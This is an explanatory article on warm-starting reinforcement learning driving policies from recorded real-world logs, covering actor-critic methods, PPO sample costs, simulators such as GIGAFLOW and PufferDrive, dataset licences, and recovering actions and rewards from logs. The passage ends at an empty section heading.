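# Warm-starting online reinforcement learning for driving from recorded real-world data

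## What does it mean to warm-start a driving policy?

Warm-starting a driving policy means training the neural networks on recorded human driving, called logs, and then continuing with reinforcement learning from there. An ordinary reinforcement learning run starts with random weights. The policy is the network that maps what a car observes to steering and acceleration. In reinforcement learning, it improves by acting, observing what follows and collecting a numerical reward. Because it experiences the consequences of its own errors during training, it can learn to recover from them, but this requires a very large amount of driving. Companies and research groups already hold large collections of logs, some of them public. Researchers often use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from Alphabet's robotaxi company, and Argoverse 2.

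The second stage, online training, almost always takes place in a simulator. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Waymo, notes that reinforcement learning for driving typically trains in simulation, and *MindDrive* (2025) does its online reinforcement learning in the driving simulator CARLA. Simulators are used because online learning means acting with a half-trained policy, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely used tutorial, gives autonomous driving as an example of where that is dangerous. Policies are sometimes trained on physical vehicles, but this is rare.

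### Driving as a sequence of decisions

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the car is in a state s and takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the car receives a reward r. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator of the same name that gives these symbols concrete meanings for real traffic. The state holds the position, heading, speed and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the colour of the traffic lights, and the road and lane edges. A real car sees only part of this, so its policy acts on an observation, though many formulas write s for both. The action is a pair of numbers, acceleration and steering curvature (the inverse of the turning radius).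 *Waymax* treats accelerations beyond 6 m/s² and curvatures beyond 0.3 per metre as physically infeasible, limits set near the extremes in the logs. A "bicycle model", which simplifies the car to one front and one rear wheel, uses the action to compute the car's next position and heading. T also includes the behaviour of other road users, which the car cannot directly control.

Researchers have to design the reward themselves. Fu and colleagues subtract one point for a collision and one for leaving the road. Lu and colleagues use distances, so their collision term is zero while the nearest vehicle is more than a metre away and falls by one point per metre inside that margin. A car that never moves scores perfectly on either reward, so the policy needs another incentive to drive. Lu and colleagues provide it by imitating human drivers, while others reward progress or reaching a destination.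 Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, find that most driving rewards are weighted sums of several such terms, including safety, efficiency and comfort.

The aim is to maximise the expected discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

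Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and the expectation averages over randomness in the environment and in the policy's actions. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

For example, suppose a car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 20 m behind another car moving at a steady 6 m/s. The gap shrinks by 4 m every second, so the cars collide after five seconds if neither changes speed. Three numbers describe the state (own speed, the leader's speed and the gap), and acceleration is the only action that matters. Li and colleagues report that a compact state of this kind is often enough for car-following. The reward is −1 for a collision, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step.

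If the car holds its speed for one 0.1-second step, the gap falls to 19.6 m. If it brakes at 1 m/s², the gap falls to 19.605 m. The reward is zero both times, so it doesn't show which action is better. But a car that keeps braking at that rate matches the leader's speed after four seconds with 12 m to spare, for a return of 0. A car that never brakes hits the leader on its fiftieth action, for a return of −0.99⁴⁹, or about −0.61. Most of the machinery of reinforcement learning exists to trace the −1 for the collision back to the earlier moment when light braking would have prevented it.

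### Actor and critic

Most current methods for continuous steering and acceleration train two networks. The actor is the policy itself: given a state, it outputs a probability distribution over actions, written π(a | s). The critic estimates future reward, and it comes in two forms:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\;\big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\,\big]\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

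Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy also picks the first action, so it is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's choices of a.

The superscript π matters a good deal for warm starts because a critic describes one particular policy and goes out of date when that policy changes. At a gap of 20 m, holding speed for one step has a Q of −0.61 if the policy then holds speed forever, and a Q of 0 if it starts to brake a tenth of a second later. Some states, however, are bad under every policy. With 1 m left and the gap still closing at 4 m/s, the car would need to brake at 8 m/s² to avoid a collision. If its limit is 6 m/s² and it has no room to swerve, V is about −0.97 at best.

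The critic learns from transitions, each a record of one step: state, action, reward, next state. One update goes as follows.

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\nabla_{\phi}\Big(\underbrace{r+\gamma\,Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')}_{\text{target}}-Q_{\phi}(s,a)\Big)^{2},\qquad a'\sim\pi_{\theta}(\cdot|s')$$

The critic's weights are φ, and the learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. That estimate comes from the target network, a lagging copy of the critic with weights φ̄, which keeps the target from moving with every update. The current actor, with weights θ, chooses the next action a′, which is not taken from the record.

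Suppose the critic now gives −0.30 for holding speed at 20 m, and −0.50 for the next state with the action the actor would take there. The reward was 0, so the target is 0.99 × (−0.50) = −0.495, and the update moves the first estimate from −0.30 towards −0.495. Over many updates, the penalty at contact spreads back, one transition at a time, to the point where the car is still 20 m away. Errors spread the same way, because a wrong estimate for the next state makes the target wrong too.

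The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\theta}(\cdot|s)}\left[Q_{\phi}(s,a)\right]$$

If the critic gives gentle braking a higher value than holding speed, this step makes the policy more likely to brake gently. Lu and colleagues use a version called soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for keeping the action distribution spread out so that the policy keeps trying different actions.

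A V-type critic cannot compare actions in this way because it takes no action as input. Methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the other common choice in driving, run the policy and then compute r + γV(s′) − V(s) for each step. If the result is positive, the step went better than the critic predicted, so the update makes that action more likely, with a limit on how far one round of updates can move the policy.

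### Logs and interaction

Both updates need transitions. In offline learning, these come from a fixed dataset recorded from other drivers, here mostly humans. The simplest offline method, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to train the actor to reproduce the logged actions, and needs neither reward nor critic. Offline reinforcement learning also attaches rewards to the logged steps and trains a critic on them. In online learning, the policy itself acts, and the simulator returns the next state and reward. Many online methods store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly.

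Offline and online reinforcement learning also differ in whether the policy can try an action and see the result. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions, because a policy must act differently from the recorded driver to do better, and the log does not show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. In the running example, a log might show a person who eased off at 20 m and settled in behind the slower car, but no case of holding speed down to the last metre, and so no collision. A critic trained on that log must still estimate the value of holding speed, which is an out-of-distribution action (one the logs do not contain for that kind of state), and nothing in the data can correct the estimate if it is too high. Online, the policy can hold its speed, hit the slower car and receive a reward of −1, which the critic can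 use to correct its estimate.

A simulator's feedback is only as reliable as its simulated traffic, though. Under log replay, other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the trained car does. This does little harm for the car ahead, which seldom responds to a car behind it. But if the policy brakes harder than the human did, a replayed car following behind can drive into it. Reactive simulation controls the other vehicles with a rule or a learned model, so the follower slows down, but the policy may come to rely on other drivers making room for it.

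### What a warm start carries over

In the strict sense, a warm start means beginning online training with weights for the actor, the critic or both that come from an offline stage. *At the Limit* (2026), a paper on autonomous drifting, makes this optional in its training algorithm. If pretrained weights are available, the algorithm loads them into the policy, the critics and their target networks. Otherwise, it initializes the policy and critics randomly.

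*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) warm-starts from weights alone. It carries over both the actor and the critic, then discards the dataset. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) gives every run the same cloned actor and compares a pretrained critic with a fresh one. Pretraining only the critic is mostly a comparison condition. Pretraining only the actor is common in practice because behaviour cloning yields an actor and no critic.

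Published systems do not always fit neatly into these categories. In *MindDrive*, the policy is a language model trained by imitation to choose driving manoeuvres, and the critic begins as a copy of that model with a new final layer. The critic therefore inherits a representation of traffic scenes but no estimate of value, because the copied weights were never trained to predict reward. *Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains on recorded traffic with a Q critic, adds attention layers to both networks, and continues in CARLA with a V critic. The paper reuses pretrained weights but does not specify which. At least part of the critic must have started afresh, because a Q network takes an action as input and a V network does not.

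Papers use the term "warm start" differently. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) uses it for filling the replay buffer with runs of the initial policy before any learning. Zhou and colleagues do the same after loading their weights, but call it "warmup". This step is part of the warm-up phase, a short stage in which the critic adjusts to the policy's own driving before the policy changes much. A warm-started run doesn't have to include this phase.

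### Two other uses of the same logs

Logs can also stay in play during online training. One way is to keep them in the data. Zhou and colleagues describe a method, RLPD, that starts from random weights and draws half of every training batch from the old dataset. The other way is to keep them in the loss, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Lu and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

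where D is the set of logged states and actions and λ sets the weight of imitation against reward. The second term is behaviour cloning, running alongside reinforcement learning for as long as training lasts. A variant replaces the logs with an anchor, a policy cloned from them and then frozen, and penalises the online policy for drifting away from it. *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (2026) belongs to this family: a policy prior learned from data steers the online updates, and its authors present the absence of offline pretraining as an advantage.

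Logs can also provide the simulated world in which the policy trains. Waymax sets up a scene from the map and the first second of a recorded drive, then either replays the rest or lets simulated drivers take over. Rewards can come from logs too. Li and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning, which uses expert driving to infer the reward the expert seems to be pursuing.

These uses can be combined, which makes it easy to credit a warm start with gains that come from another use of the data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) takes its scenes from the Waymo dataset and keeps its policy near an anchor cloned from human driving, but the policy starts from random weights, so there is no warm start. Dong and colleagues combine a warm start with retained data by loading a pretrained actor and also putting the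 offline data into the replay buffer. To measure what the warm start itself adds, an experiment has to keep the scenes, the buffer and the loss fixed and change only the weights at the first online step.

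## Why does reinforcement learning need so much driving experience?

Reinforcement learning needs far more examples than behaviour cloning because each transition gives the policy only a reward, often zero or close to it, instead of the action a human took. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO works well "in the billion-sample regime". *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trains every policy it compares for 1.5 billion agent steps. An agent step is one decision by one simulated road user, usually covering 0.1 seconds. Both papers use self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the simulated cars, so a scene with 32 cars yields 320 agent steps per simulated second.

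### Random policies rarely reach useful situations

An untrained policy picks its actions almost at random. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025), each car chooses among seven accelerations from −4 to 4 m/s² and 13 steering angles, ten times a second. Random accelerations mostly cancel out, so a car that starts at rest and never steers typically ends up about 13 m from its starting point after nine seconds. Accelerating steadily at 2 m/s² would take it 81 m. A car that also steers at random often hits something or leaves the road before the nine seconds are up.

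Many reward functions give no reward for attempts that fall short of the goal. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), a car is rewarded only if it gets within 2 m of its goal in at most 80 steps, and the simulator removes cars that crash or leave the road. A random policy therefore gathers plenty of data on the first few seconds of a scene and almost none on merging or crossing a junction. Until some car reaches its goal by luck, the critic has no success to learn from. Recorded scenes help because some of their goals are easy to reach. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues found in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) that a small extra reward for moving along the lane sped up early training. An actor cloned from recorded driving avoids most of this problem because it can already drive to the junction.

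### Good policies rarely fail

Once the policy can drive, it has the opposite problem, because hardly anything goes wrong. Marvi and colleagues update their policy on batches of 131,072 steps. At ten steps a second, that is about 1,311 ten-second scenes. If one scene in 1,000 ends in a crash, a batch contains about 1.3 crashes on average, and roughly one batch in four contains none. If the policy becomes ten times safer, it crashes about once every seven or eight batches.

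The rest of the batch is mostly routine steps whose outcomes the critic already predicts well. Their advantage (outcome minus prediction) is near zero, so they barely change the policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard every step whose advantage is below 1% of a running average of the largest values. This removes about 80% of their data and raises training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. The simulator still generates the discarded steps, so the filter mainly reduces computation on the network.

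Marvi and colleagues try to make difficult scenes more common. They reward half of the cars for making their neighbours' networks less certain, which pushes the other half into situations they handle badly. On Argoverse 2, a dataset neither policy had trained on, their policy reached its goal without a collision in 82.4% of scenes, compared with 78.0% for ordinary self-play. On held-out Waymo scenes the gain was only 0.12 percentage points, and their policy collided slightly more often than the self-play policy.

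Some situations are rare in the recorded scenes. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of goals in their training data lay behind the car. Their fully trained agents reached only 53.5% of the goals in 13 hand-made scenes where the goals were behind the car. After 15 more minutes of training on those scenes, the agents reached every goal.

### Consequences arrive late, and the gradient is noisy

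In the running example, a car that holds its speed 20 m behind a slower one crashes on its fiftieth action. PPO usually assigns the blame with generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the critic's later surprises and shrinks them with distance:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a crash affects the advantages of earlier actions. *GPUDrive* (2024) uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so the effect shrinks by about 6% for each step back from the crash. If the critic starts by predicting zero everywhere, the only prediction error is the −1 at the crash. The last action then receives an advantage of −1 and the first, 49 steps earlier, receives about −0.05. This is nearly the reverse of what is useful, because the last few actions came too late to prevent the crash. The critic corrects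 this only gradually, as its estimates for earlier states come to reflect the penalty.

Longer steps reduce the delay. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues train with 0.3-second steps, chosen partly through an automated search over settings, and γ = 0.999. The first action then receives about −0.43.

Each crash also penalises everything the car did on the way to it, including harmless steering corrections. The policy gradient averages the changes that would make each sampled action in the batch more likely, weighted by the action's advantage. Only an average over many samples separates the actions that caused crashes from those that happened to precede them. Suppose we tested whether a change to the policy had cut its crash rate by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9 per 1,000 scenes. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 760,000 scenes with each version, or 76 million steps each.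 PPO doesn't run this test, but it has to find the same improvement in the same kind of data.

### PPO discards its data

PPO is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns from data gathered by the current policy. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\theta}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

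where π_old is the policy that gathered the batch and ρ measures how much more or less likely the updated policy is to take the same action. With the usual ε of 0.2, the objective gives no further credit for making a good action more than 20% likelier, or a bad one more than 20% less likely. The advantages describe the old policy and become less accurate as the new one moves away from it. After a few passes PPO therefore throws the batch away and drives again. *GPUDrive* makes five passes over each batch and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make three. A run of 1.5 billion steps with Marvi and colleagues' batch size consists of about 11,400 batches, each gathered, used and deleted.

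Off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic reuse old transitions from a replay buffer, so they usually need fewer steps than PPO. But they depend on the critic's estimates for actions that the buffer may not contain. PPO's need for more steps matters less when a simulator can produce new data quickly.

### GIGAFLOW: a trillion steps of self-play

The largest published test of this approach is GIGAFLOW, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulator and training system. It runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on one machine with eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. One policy controls them all. The policy trains on eight randomly distorted synthetic maps and uses no human driving data. The reward combines reaching goals with penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for these terms, so some are cautious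 and a few will drive against the traffic.

The machine simulates and learns from 4.4 billion transitions an hour, equivalent to 42 years of driving. A full run takes just under ten days and covers a trillion transitions, or 9,500 years and 1.6 billion km of driving. It costs less than $8,000, at a reported price of under $5 per million km.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested snapshots of the policy in a scene where an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million training transitions, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 10 billion, some cars from the far left lane got through, and after 100 billion all of them did reliably. A harder scene, in which three streams of traffic merge without lights, took the full trillion transitions.

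They then ran the finished policy on three outside benchmarks without any further training:

| Test | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes (driving score) | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes (driving score) | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes (driving score) | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan Val14, reactive traffic (score) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |
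| Waymax, scenes with the car off the road | 0.43% | 1.11% |

The earlier CARLA results come from the authors' reruns of a hand-designed expert, and the earlier Waymax figures come from a behaviour-cloned policy. In Waymax, the reinforcement learning policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the authors judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and its fault. But it did not drive much like the recorded humans. Its path differed from theirs by 5.87 m on average, compared with 2.26 m for behaviour cloning. It scored 0.62 in Waymo's test of realistic traffic simulation, where the recorded drives score 0.72.

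The best-known figure from the paper, 17.5 years of driving (more than 3 million km) between incidents, comes from a self-play test. Fifty copies of the policy, all set to drive cautiously, shared the road with no simulated noise in their movements, made 15 decisions a second and perceived vehicles as slightly larger than they were. For reference, the paper cites an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. The simulated test is stricter in that it counts even light contact, but every other driver in it is a careful copy of the policy under test, so it does not show that the policy would be safer than a person among human drivers.

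Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained agents for only 2 billion steps, which took one GPU a day. The agents reached 99.8% of their goals in 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes but still crashed about once every 30 minutes.

### The falling cost of a step

Runs of this size became practical only recently. *Nocturne* (2022) introduced a simulator built on Waymo's recorded scenes that runs at about 2,000 steps a second. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues report that a policy needed about 48 hours of training in it to reach 80% of its goals. GPUDrive simulates many scenes at once on a graphics processor, trains at about 50,000 steps a second and reaches the same level in 1.7 hours. PufferDrive, a rebuilt version with less overhead in memory and batching, trains at 320,000 steps a second and reaches it in about four minutes.

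PufferDrive runs training steps 160 times faster than Nocturne and needs fewer of them, roughly 77 million instead of 350 million. Together, these improvements cut training time about 720-fold. Better implementations and settings can therefore reduce the amount of experience needed, even without human data.

Simulators are often faster than these figures suggest, because training time also includes running and updating the network. GPUDrive's paper reports a million simulation steps a second. Marvi and colleagues also simulate more than a million a second in PufferDrive, but they train at only about 46,000 steps a second on one older GPU, so a run of 1.5 billion steps takes nine hours.

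At ten steps a second, a real car would need 4.8 years of continuous driving to collect 1.5 billion steps, and 63 years to collect the 20 billion used in recent self-play runs with a human anchor. A fleet of 1,000 cars could in principle collect those 20 billion steps in about 23 days, but PPO needs new data from the latest version of the policy, including the early versions that can barely drive. Even if the agents trained by Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues had crashed as rarely throughout training as they did at the end, their 2 billion steps would have included about 110,000 crashes.

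### Why camera-based policies are different

All the policies discussed so far receive a list of positions, speeds and road edges, which a small network can process quickly. An end-to-end policy works from camera images, so the simulator has to render an image for every car at every step, and a much larger network has to process it.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built a simulator called Gigapixel to render scenes quickly. It shows vehicles as plain boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres, and runs at about 50,000 agent steps a second on one GPU. Photorealistic simulators are far slower. But with a large driving network, running and updating the network takes most of the time. Rowe and colleagues judged direct self-play reinforcement learning from pixels "prohibitively sample-inefficient" for models of this size.

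Training had two stages. First, a small teacher network, which receives positions and speeds directly, learned by reinforcement learning for 25 billion steps, which took 24 hours on eight GPUs. A camera-based student then learned from the teacher by a method called DAgger. The student drives, the teacher computes the action it would take in each state the student reaches, and the student trains to match that action. The student therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes, as it would in reinforcement learning. It trained for only 150 million steps, but this took 36 hours on eight GPUs of the same type.

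Dividing steps by time gives about 290,000 steps a second for the teacher and about 1,160 for the student. At the student's speed, the teacher's 25 billion steps would have taken some 250 days. This comparison is rough because the student's time includes computing the teacher's answers. Rowe and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, using a small image network to make reinforcement learning feasible. DAgger reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning. It still relied on the teacher's 25 billion steps, so the approach moves most of the trial and error to a network that needs little compute per step.

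### What this means for a warm start

The benefit of a warm start depends on how many steps it saves and how long each one takes. The table shows the time needed for a billion steps at the speeds above. The hardware differs from row to row, so only the large differences matter.

| Setting | Steps per second | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW, eight GPUs | 1,200,000 | 14 minutes |
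| PufferDrive, one GPU | 320,000 | 52 minutes |
| GPUDrive, one GPU | 50,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Nocturne, one GPU | 2,000 | 5.8 days |
| Camera-based student in Gigapixel, eight GPUs | about 1,160 | 10 days |
| One real car | 10 | 3.2 years |

A cloned actor mainly shortens the early stage, when a random policy is still learning to stay on the road. In GIGAFLOW, the first 100 million transitions take less than 90 seconds, so skipping them saves almost no time. Most of the run is spent on rare, difficult interactions, which appear in few human logs. With a camera-based network, the same 100 million transitions take about a day on eight GPUs, and in a real car they would take nearly four months and cause many crashes. Pretraining on logs therefore helps much more where transitions are slow or dangerous to collect than in a fast simulator that works from positions and speeds. In the fast simulator,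 it needs some other benefit to be worthwhile, such as making the policy drive more like a person.

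## How do recorded drives become training data for reinforcement learning?

A driving log consists mostly of the position, heading and speed of every road user near the recording car, sampled ten times a second, along with a map. A transition also needs an action and a reward, which logs don't contain, so researchers have to compute both before they can train a critic. How well this works depends on what the recording car measured and on how the publisher chose and cleaned the scenes.

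### What the public datasets contain

Waymo recorded the 103,354 segments of its Open Motion Dataset in six American cities. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) describe choosing these 20-second segments by searching a far larger archive for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, close encounters and hard accelerations. They then cut the segments into scenes of 91 positions. *MotionLM* (2023) counts 1.1 million nine-second examples in the dataset, but these overlap so much that they cover each recorded second almost five times.

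Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) took the scenes in *Argoverse 2* from drives recorded by Argo AI's self-driving fleet. They scored every track for unusual motion, complex road layout and crowding, and kept those with high scores.

| | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Argoverse 2 Motion Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 574 hours | 763 hours |
| Scene length | 20 s, cut to 9.1 s | 11 s |
| Sampling rate | 10 Hz | 10 Hz |
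| Cities | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit, Seattle | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. |
| Distinct roads | 1,750 km | 2,220 km |
| Sizes of road users | 3D boxes | none |
| Driver of the recording car | unlabelled mix of people and software | not stated |
| Licence | non-commercial, no use in vehicles | non-commercial (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0) |

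According to Waymo's *FAQ*, the recording car in the Waymo data was driven sometimes manually and sometimes autonomously, and users cannot tell which is which. A policy cloned from the recording car therefore partly copies Waymo's driving software, although papers often describe the data as expert human driving.

Two other datasets, nuPlan and inD, appear often in this literature. nuPlan, from the self-driving company Motional, contains roughly 1,300 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, sampled at 20 Hz. For inD, researchers in Aachen used drones to film four German intersections for about ten hours at 25 Hz. Both are free for non-commercial research.

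Dataset licences limit how a warm-started policy can be used. Waymo (2025) forbids using its data, or any model trained on or refined with it, to operate a vehicle or help operate one. Its list of unacceptable uses includes training a prototype object detector on the data for a car on a test track. So a policy pretrained on these logs cannot go into a real car, even for a private test, unless Waymo grants a separate licence. Further training in simulation does not lift the restriction. Argoverse's *Terms and Conditions* also limit the data to non-commercial use but have no clause about vehicles.

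### Choosing a driver and building the observation

Researchers first decide whose driving to learn from. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses the recording car, the only road user whose track never has gaps. Each nine-second scene yields 90 transitions, and all 574 hours yield about 21 million. PufferDrive, the fast simulator from the previous section, trains on that many steps in just over a minute. Simulation can supply far more data than logs can, so the value of logs must come from showing what competent drivers do.

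Adding the tracks of other road users gives much more data. The Waymo dataset has 7.64 million tracks that average seven seconds, or about 540 million steps, though many belong to pedestrians, cyclists and stationary cars. Observations for other road users are also less reliable because the log shows the scene from the recording car's position. It may lack a pedestrian whom another driver could see, or include one whom that driver could not. Tracks also have gaps, such as when a vehicle passes behind a truck, so Ettinger and colleagues attach a "valid" flag to each step.

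The next job is to rewrite the scene from the chosen driver's point of view, with the car at the origin and facing forward. A left turn in Detroit then looks much like a left turn in Phoenix. Guillen-Perez describes each moment with 301 numbers:

- the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn
- ten numbers for each of the 15 nearest road users, covering position, velocity, heading, size and type
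- 50 points on nearby lane centres and ten on crosswalks
- ten waypoints along the route
- eight numbers for the goal, stop signs and traffic lights

The waypoints come from the path the driver later took. A simulator can supply them from the same log during online training, but a real car would need a route planner. If the waypoints are evenly spaced in time, the distances between them also reveal the speed the driver chose. Guillen-Perez then rescales every input to zero mean and unit variance. A warm start has to keep these scaling constants along with the weights, or the pretrained networks will receive inputs on a different scale when online training begins.

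### Recovering the missing actions

The log does not record the pedals or the steering wheel. An inverse vehicle model works backwards from two successive states to the action that would have connected them. For the bicycle model in Waymax, Fu and colleagues use

$$a=\frac{v'-v}{\Delta t},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\theta'-\theta}{v\,\Delta t+\tfrac12 a\,\Delta t^{2}}$$

where v is speed, θ is heading, κ is the steering curvature and Δt is the time step. The denominator of the second formula is the distance travelled. Suppose the car in the running example speeds up from 10.0 to 10.3 m/s in 0.1 seconds. Its acceleration is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 m/s², and it covers 1.015 m. If its heading turns by 0.01 radians on the way, the curvature is about 0.0099 per metre, a bend with a radius of about 100 m.

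This works well when the speeds are clean. Suppose instead that the log has only positions, each with an independent error of 5 cm (one standard deviation). The acceleration then depends on three positions:

$$a_t\approx\frac{x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^{2}},\qquad \sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt{1^2+2^2+1^2}\;\sigma_x}{\Delta t^{2}}=\frac{\sqrt{6}\times 0.05}{0.1^{2}}\approx 12\ \text{m/s}^2$$

An error of 12 m/s² is four times the true value of 3 m/s² and exceeds the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage. The error is this large because the calculation divides by the square of a small time step, so sampling more often makes it worse.

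Using more than three positions for each estimate reduces the error. Fitting a parabola to 11 positions, which span one second, cuts it from 12 to about 0.34 m/s², but also blurs any manoeuvre much shorter than a second, such as brief, hard braking.

Published tracks are smoother than the 5 cm example. Ettinger and colleagues labelled theirs with offline software that refines each object's track using the whole recording, including later frames. Wilson and colleagues smoothed their positions over time but warn that the tracks still contain errors typical of live tracking software. Smoothing helps because it makes errors in neighbouring positions more similar, and an error shared by all three positions cancels out.

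Results from Waymax suggest that errors in the recording car's logged positions are small. Fu and colleagues replayed those positions in the simulator, which derived speeds from the positions and accelerations from the speeds. The motion exceeded 6 m/s² or a curvature of 0.3 per metre in only 4.3% of scenes. Independent errors would have to be below about 1 cm for a rate that low, since errors of 5 cm would push the acceleration above 6 m/s² in practically every scene. Errors are probably larger for other vehicles, which the recording car tracks from a distance.

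At low speed, small heading errors cause large errors in curvature. A car travelling at 0.1 m/s moves 1 cm per step, so a heading error of 0.01 radians produces a curvature of 1 per metre, more than three times the Waymax limit.

Guillen-Perez gets actions from the Waymax inverse model and clips accelerations to between −10 and 8 m/s². Clipping keeps each scene as an unbroken sequence, whereas deleting the out-of-range steps would leave gaps. But a clipped action no longer leads to the recorded next state, so the critic trains on a few transitions that violate the simulator's physics.

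A good way to check the recovered actions is to feed them back through the forward model. When Fu and colleagues did this, the replayed car stayed within 0.04 m of its recorded path on average, or 0.09 m after they rounded the actions to a fixed grid. Using the same vehicle model for the logs and the simulator also matters for a warm start, because each action then has the same effect in both stages.

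### Adding rewards and marking the end of an episode

The reward is a formula applied to the recorded states. Guillen-Perez uses

$$R=\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\,r_{\text{route}}-5\,p_{\text{safety}}-3\,p_{\text{comfort}}}{10}\right)$$

The route term rewards speed along the intended path and penalizes straying from it. The safety term grows once the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, falls below 2.5 seconds. The comfort term adds the squared acceleration to the squared rate of turn, so any noise in the recovered motion affects it. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

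In the running example, the gap is 20 m and closes at 4 m/s, so the time to collision is five seconds and the safety penalty is zero. It starts only when the gap is below 10 m. Under the simpler reward from the first section, −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the finished transition for the step from 10.0 to 10.3 m/s looks like this:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| State | own speed 10.0 m/s, leader's speed 6.0 m/s, gap 20.0 m |
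| Action | 3 m/s² |
| Reward | 0 |
| Next state | own speed 10.3 m/s, leader's speed 6.0 m/s, gap 19.585 m |

Researchers can change the reward and relabel the whole dataset without new driving, but some rewards depend on information that the logs don't contain. In *AD4RL*, Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024) labelled about a million transitions from recordings of US Highway 101 with a reward that includes a term for driving near a desired speed. The recordings don't include the drivers' desired speeds, so the researcher has to assume one. Goals raise a similar problem, because if the goal is the place where the recorded car ended up, every log counts as a success.

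Each transition also needs a flag d for whether the episode ended there. The flag enters the critic's target as

$$r+\gamma\,(1-d)\,Q(s',a')$$

A crash ends the drive, so d = 1 correctly removes all future reward. At the end of a nine-second scene, the drive continued and only the recording stopped, so setting d = 1 there would wrongly train the critic to assign no value to anything after that point. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Guillen-Perez uses, this would mostly distort the last two or three seconds of each scene, which is still a large share of the data. The drawback of this low discount factor is that a crash 49 steps away gets a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.61 at the running example's discount factor of 0.99.

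### What the logs leave out

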